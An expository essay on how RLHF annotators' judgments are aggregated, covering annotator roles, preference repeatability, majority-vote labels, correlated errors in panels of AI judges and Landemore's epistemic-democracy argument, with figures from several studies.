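Many comparisons in RLHF have a correct answer because they depend on facts, such as whether a program runs or which response gives the right dose of a medicine. If annotators split 60 to 40 over the dose, a fair compromise between the two figures would not be useful.

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. Under the evidence model, an annotator's judgment is a reason to believe something, such as that a claim is false. Under the authority model, annotators who represent the public have some right to decide how a system behaves, whether or not their decision matches an independent standard. Under the extension model, annotators apply the developers' judgment to cases the developers have no time to look at.

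These roles call for different annotators. For a question about medicine, Coyne would choose people with relevant expertise. If annotators exercise authority, a random and representative group matters more, and removing people for disagreeing with the others would undermine the reason for asking them.

Under the extension model, even questions of style have a kind of correct answer, the one the developers would have chosen. Coyne places OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, in this category. OpenAI's researchers said that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they selected annotators by how well their labels matched the researchers' own. Anthropic's 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant is closer to the evidence model. Anthropic's researchers mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves,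 and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd.

Annotators' answers can also be evidence of what a community believes. Coyne gives the example of whether reproducing offensive words from popular music is itself offensive. There may be no answer independent of people's attitudes, but a representative sample of annotators can estimate how many people take offence. A 60 to 40 split among the annotators would then be an estimate of how the community is divided rather than noise.

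A single topic can raise more than one kind of question. Who won the 2020 US presidential election is a matter of fact, but Coyne thinks the public should have a say in whether a chatbot answers that question. Coyne therefore recommends collecting separate judgments on qualities such as accuracy and offensiveness, rather than one overall preference. Developers would still have to decide how much each quality counts, and they can't settle that by checking facts.

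### How much disagreement is repeatable

Asking the same person twice helps to distinguish noise from settled differences. The earlier 60 to 40 split between two outputs could arise because every annotator picks the first output 60 percent of the time, independently on each occasion. A person's two answers would then match only 52 percent of the time. If the split came from two groups with firm preferences, each person's answers would always match.

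Halpern and colleagues note that datasets with one comparison per annotator look the same whether everyone is indifferent or the population divides evenly into two strongly opposed camps. Under some assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the different types of people in the population.

The available repeat tests point to a good deal of randomness in people's choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same pairs of chatbot responses again after three days. They chose the same response in 73.9 percent of cases where they had first called it much better, and in 58.6 percent where they had called it slightly better. In some of the remaining cases, they may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other response, and ten people are too few for precise estimates. The lower consistency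 for slight preferences fits the Bradley–Terry model, in which close comparisons are the least reliable.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports 683 cases in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, in which the same person rated identical or nearly identical exchanges. In 20 percent of them, the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" ratings of 10, 50 and 100. It seems a mistake to treat that person's ratings as either a value to respect or evidence about quality.

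PluriHarms is a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are. Ghafouri and colleagues compared its ratings for pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, and found that about 17 percent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. The less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict for 18.6 percent of prompts.

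That pattern is a problem for the estimation view, because averaging cancels out errors only if they don't lean in one direction. The pattern doesn't show which group is right. Someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so part of the difference may come from the limits of the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators produces a better reward model.

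Other disagreements are stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar the two responses in a pair were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again in reverse order, their second rating was never more than one point from the first. Yet different annotators agreed only weakly about similarity of meaning, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. These results show that people can apply different standards consistently, although the annotators were judging similarity rather than preference.

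Annotators can disagree consistently without disagreeing about values. An annotator who always mistakes a confident tone for accuracy will repeat the error. One annotator might also consistently take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeat tests cannot detect this difference in interpretation. Clearer instructions might remove it, but they wouldn't resolve a real conflict of values.

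### Majority-vote labels

Developers who collect several judgments of each pair often keep only the majority's choice. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these majority labels produces a reward that follows the Copeland rule, which ranks outputs by head-to-head majority wins minus losses. The reasoning is the same as for the Borda result, except that each P(y, z) is now 0 or 1, so an output's average success depends only on how many rivals it beats. In the example with rankings ABC and BCA, fitting the majority labels puts A first, while fitting the individual votes puts B first.

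Xiao and colleagues use this result to explain why RLHF works well despite its theoretical failings. They argue that usually only one annotator labels each comparison. Every P(y, z) in the data is then already 0 or 1, so standard training is the same as the Copeland version and ranks a Condorcet winner first if the labels contain one.

The majority in that argument, though, is a single annotator's label, which may not match the majority view in the wider population. Suppose a different randomly chosen annotator labels each of the three pairs in the example. A wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.36, and B wins both of its with probability 0.40. In the remaining cases the labels form a cycle and all three outputs tie. So A, the output that the population's majority prefers, is less likely than B to come first.

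Majority labels also weaken the claim that the reward model is a maximum likelihood estimate. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that no i.i.d. noise model over rankings makes the Copeland rule a maximum likelihood estimator. Combined with Xiao and colleagues' result, this suggests that taking majority votes and then maximising likelihood does not give a maximum likelihood estimate from the original votes. Neither paper draws this conclusion. The inference also has a gap, because Conitzer and Sandholm's theorem assumes full rankings, while RLHF datasets consist of pairwise labels that may cover only a few of the possible pairs.

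Majority labels discard the margin of the vote. If annotators are right 60 percent of the time, a vote of 6 to 5 multiplies the odds in favour of the winning output by 1.5, and a vote of 11 to 0 multiplies them by about 86, but both votes produce the same label. For a single factual comparison, losing the margin doesn't change the answer, because the majority's choice is the best estimate either way. The loss matters when developers combine many comparisons into one set of scores, because a nearly tied vote then counts as much as a unanimous one.

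Coyne accepts majority labels for objective facts but not for community standards. If 60 percent of a community finds a joke offensive, the correct estimate is 60 percent, but a majority label records only that the joke is offensive.

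## Pooling factual and moral judgments from people and AI models

Developers also use panels of AI models to check facts, review code and grade other models' answers. These verdicts can be right or wrong, and by the jury theorem, a large panel of competent, independent judges is almost certain to be right. Many AI models are competent at these tasks, but they tend to be wrong on the same questions, which is called error correlation.

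### How shared errors limit a large panel

A standard model of shared errors gives each judge a hidden score on each question:

Z = √ρ W + √(1 − ρ) ε.

The whole panel shares one W, and each judge has a separate ε. Both are drawn from a standard normal distribution. A low W might represent a misleadingly worded question. The latent correlation ρ determines how much of the score Z the judges share. A judge answers wrongly when Z falls below −Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Each judge is therefore correct with probability p.

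In a very large panel the individual draws cancel out, so the majority is wrong whenever the shared part, √ρ W, falls below the cut-off. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, show that this happens with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ).

Suppose each judge is right 80 percent of the time and ρ is 0.58, roughly the average that Li and Hai measured between models from different families. Φ⁻¹(0.8) is 0.84 and √0.58 is 0.76, so as the panel grows, its error rate approaches a limit of Φ(−1.105), or about 13 percent, compared with 20 percent for a single judge. The correlations varied widely between pairs of models. The limit is about 4 percent at a correlation of 0.24, near the bottom of the range, and about 18 percent at 0.85, near the top.

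A better rule for counting the votes may not remove this limit. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that even the best possible rule has it if all models are equally accurate, equally correlated with each other, and as likely to err on true statements as on false ones.

The latent correlation is higher than the ordinary correlation between the judges' errors. For two judges with p = 0.8, a latent correlation of 0.58 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.35. When one judge is wrong, the other is wrong 48 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent if the judges were independent.

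### Nine models, two effective votes

The effective number of votes is how many independent votes would carry as much information as a correlated panel. Suppose k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ. The average of their errors then varies as much as the average from

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/φ.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine models provided 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6.

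The panel's majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. Kohli simulated models that had the same individual error patterns but voted independently, and their majority was right about 94 percent of the time. All nine real models were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. On two similar datasets, the panel did worse than its best member, though nobody could have identified that member without an answer key.

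Giving more weight to the more accurate models raised the panel's accuracy only to 72.2 percent. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules that also account for correlations between models. Kohli tried weighting votes by their correlations, which helped on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority on another.

The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. If most of them mislabelled an item and all nine models got it right, the models would appear to share an error. Such mislabelling cannot explain the whole result, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of people agreed. It had 1.99 on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses and the right choice is fixed in advance.

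Kohli reports 5.79 effective votes for people on the same sentence pairs, which suggests that people's errors are much less correlated. But Kohli simulated the panel by drawing ten labels at random for each item from the pooled answers of the 100 annotators. The simulated people therefore share errors only because some items divide the annotators more than others. Ten colleagues with the same training might make much more similar errors.

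Kohli's nine models all date from 2025 or earlier, but newer models also make correlated errors. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on the same three sources of questions. Together, the 32 models provided between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. On the main dataset, this implies an average error correlation of about 0.49, which is higher than among Kohli's nine.

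### Choosing a threshold by the cost of errors

A simple majority is a poor rule when one kind of error is much worse than the other. For example, approving broken code may do more harm than rejecting good code, so a reviewer might require seven approvals out of nine. *A Statistical Approach to Epistemic Democracy* (2012) covers such cases by allowing a voting rule to maximise expected utility instead of likelihood, which takes the consequences of errors into account.

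Li and Hai tested this approach with 174,384 votes from 28 models. The models approved or rejected factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Each rule's loss was the share of good items it rejected plus κ times the share of bad items it accepted. κ is higher when bad items are more common or when accepting them does more harm.

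Asking the same model again barely helped. The median latent correlation between repeated answers was 1.00, and taking the majority of three answers from one model reduced the loss by only 0.001 on average.

The researchers then used half of the items to choose how many approvals each panel should require, and tested the choices on the other half. With losses multiplied by 100, majority voting averaged a loss of 60.25. Choosing the threshold based on losses, while treating errors as independent, reduced this to 52.50, and modelling the correlations reduced it further to 50.77. Modelling the correlations accounted for only about one fifth of the total 15.7 percent reduction.

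If models' errors are more strongly correlated on bad items than on good ones, approval from all nine members of a panel can be weaker evidence that an item is good than approval from eight. Li and Hai found this in a theoretical example, but in their data the average correlations for good and bad items were nearly the same.

### Where panels do help

Panels do better on questions with many possible wrong answers. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) gave the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a competition for secondary-school students, to four models from different developers. Each model solved every problem once, and the most common answer became the panel's answer. The panel solved 70.0 percent of the problems, compared with 43.3 percent when the answer was the most common of 32 from a single model.

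Some of that gain could have come from better models on the panel. But when Liu matched the panels for size and individual accuracy, panels of different models still beat repeated samples of one model by 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points.

The four models were not unusually independent. Liu measured an average error correlation of 0.47 between models from different families, compared with 0.52 within a family and 0.68 between repeated answers from one model. The 0.47 is higher than Kohli's 0.391. The difference is that on a maths problem, models can all be wrong without giving the same wrong answer. If four models answer 204, 204, 117 and 36, the correct answer of 204 wins with only two votes. On a yes-or-no question, the two wrong models would have given the same answer and tied the vote.

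The advantage of voting shrinks when models give the same wrong answer. The four models never all gave the same wrong answer on the AIME 2024 problems, but they did on 3.0 percent of a set of graduate-level science questions and on 14.3 percent of a general knowledge test with ten options per question. In some of the science cases, every model had applied the same textbook convention where it didn't fit. Liu also found that voting does not beat the strongest member of a panel when the members are very unequal.

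Pooling judgments may add little accuracy when only two verdicts are possible. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) used small language models to judge whether answers were correct. The best single judge was right 89.55 percent of the time, and voting in panels of three added just 0.06 percentage points.

### Landemore's argument for large, inclusive groups

The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that large, inclusive groups can make better decisions than small groups of experts because their members see a problem in different ways. In her account, people first deliberate, which lets them combine their ideas, and then vote by majority. She uses the jury theorem to explain why the vote should favour the better option.

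Critics usually object that the public may lack the competence and independence that the jury theorem assumes. Landemore also appeals to the "miracle of aggregation", in which random errors cancel out. If 90 of 100 voters guess and ten know the answer, the guesses should split about evenly and the informed voters should decide the result. The economist Bryan Caplan objected in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that voters' mistakes about economics lean in one direction. Landemore replies that a free society contains enough different ways of thinking to keep most errors from leaning the same way. Her use of the jury theorem therefore depends on how diverse people's thinking is.

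Her argument for deliberation relies on a theorem that the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. In their model, each person improves a solution by their own method until they get stuck, and someone with a different method can then continue from that point. The theorem's diversity condition requires that, for every solution short of the best, someone in the population can improve it. The theorem also assumes that everyone recognises an improvement when they see it and that no individual always finds the best solution. Under these conditions, a large enough group chosen at random will outperform an equally large group of the best individuals, because the best individuals are so alike that they get stuck in the same places.

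The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that this result is close to trivial. The random group wins because the assumptions guarantee that someone in it can always make progress, while the top performers are in effect copies of one person. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) adds that the result depends heavily on ability. Someone who can improve a solution when nobody else can is able as well as different, so the theorem doesn't show that diversity matters more than ability. The paper also points out that the jury theorem and the miracle of aggregation assume that voters have some knowledge.

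Landemore lists reasonably able participants among the theorem's conditions, which answers the charge that she ignores ability. She argues that, under the right conditions, including everyone makes a group more likely to reach right or at least better answers, because it is the simplest way to include many perspectives. Her argument leaves open whether the public meets those conditions on any given question.

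### Whether AI panels are diverse enough

Error correlation does not directly measure the diversity that Hong and Page's theorem requires. A majority vote fails when most members share an error, whereas in their model a single dissenter with a better idea is enough to improve the group's answer. In Kohli's panel, at least one of the nine models chose the correct label on 949 of the 1,000 items, but the majority was right on only 720.

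The figure of 949 is less impressive than it looks, because if nine judges guessed at random among three labels, at least one would be right 97 percent of the time. Dissent helps only if the rest of the group can tell that the dissenter is right. Laddha and colleagues tested something similar by having three models criticise one another's verdicts for up to five rounds, and accuracy fell in every configuration they tried.

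A larger panel is not necessarily more diverse, as the results for 32 models show. Using models from many companies does not guarantee diversity either. In Kohli's study, each of the three pairs of models with the most strongly correlated errors consisted of models from two different companies.

Some evidence does favour diversity. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two members with less accurate models that made different errors. The best replacements raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points in all eight comparisons. This fits Hong and Page's idea that the best individuals can be too alike, although most members of the improved panels were still among the most accurate models. The gains may be smaller on new questions, because the researchers chose the replacements using the same questions on which they measured accuracy.

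These experiments give a reason to doubt that Landemore's argument applies to a large panel of AI models. They don't test her claim about people, whose different jobs and upbringings may give them more varied perspectives than models trained on similar text.

### Moral questions without an answer key

Landemore's argument requires a standard of correctness that is independent of the procedure used to decide. She defends the view that some political decisions are better than others by such a standard, and calls this view political cognitivism. The standard can be relative to a community's circumstances and values, so it need not be a universal moral truth. For instance, a community that wants to reduce child poverty can be mistaken about which policy would do so.

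This defence works less well when people disagree about values. Joseph Schumpeter argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that there is no single common good on which rational argument could make everyone agree, because people's ultimate values differ. Sean Ingham's *Disagreement and Epistemic Arguments for Democracy* (2013) raises a problem that remains even if a correct standard exists. Showing that democracy tends to produce good outcomes seems to require a view about which outcomes are good. Citizens often disagree about that, and those who reject a standard have no reason to be impressed that a procedure meets it.

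Even if a moral question has a correct answer, the jury theorem helps only if the judges are right more than half the time. As with factual questions, we can't tell from the split of votes whether they are, and without an answer key we can't check their record either.

Some statistical methods estimate each judge's competence from patterns of agreement alone. But they must assume that judges are generally better than chance, which is what we wanted to check. They can also overestimate the competence of judges who make the same errors. When Kohli applied one such method, Dawid–Skene, to the sentence pairs, it was 70.7 percent accurate, slightly below the 72.0 percent for majority voting.

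Testing judges on uncontroversial moral questions would not show how reliable they are on controversial ones. Almost everyone agrees that torturing people for fun is wrong, but a judge who gets this right might still be unreliable about euthanasia. Broad agreement can also be wrong, as the long acceptance of slavery in many societies shows. The correlation between judges' errors is equally hard to measure, because two judges who agree may both be right or both be wrong.

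Researchers can avoid these problems by pooling moral judgments to represent opinion rather than to find the truth. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2018) uses data from 1.3 million people who judged whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. It models individual participants' preferences and combines them to choose an action in new dilemmas. The model treats noise in people's answers as deviation from their own preferences rather than from a moral truth.

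Li and colleagues applied a similar standard to AI judgments of whether online comments were toxic, a question that is at least partly moral. Their answer key was the share of people who called each comment toxic, based on 176,251 human votes on 1,000 comments. The share of their panel of 32 models that called a comment toxic matched the human share about as closely as the answers of 1.5 randomly chosen people would. This comparison measures only how accurately the panel estimates public opinion. If most people wrongly considered a comment harmless, a panel that matched the answer key perfectly would also be wrong.
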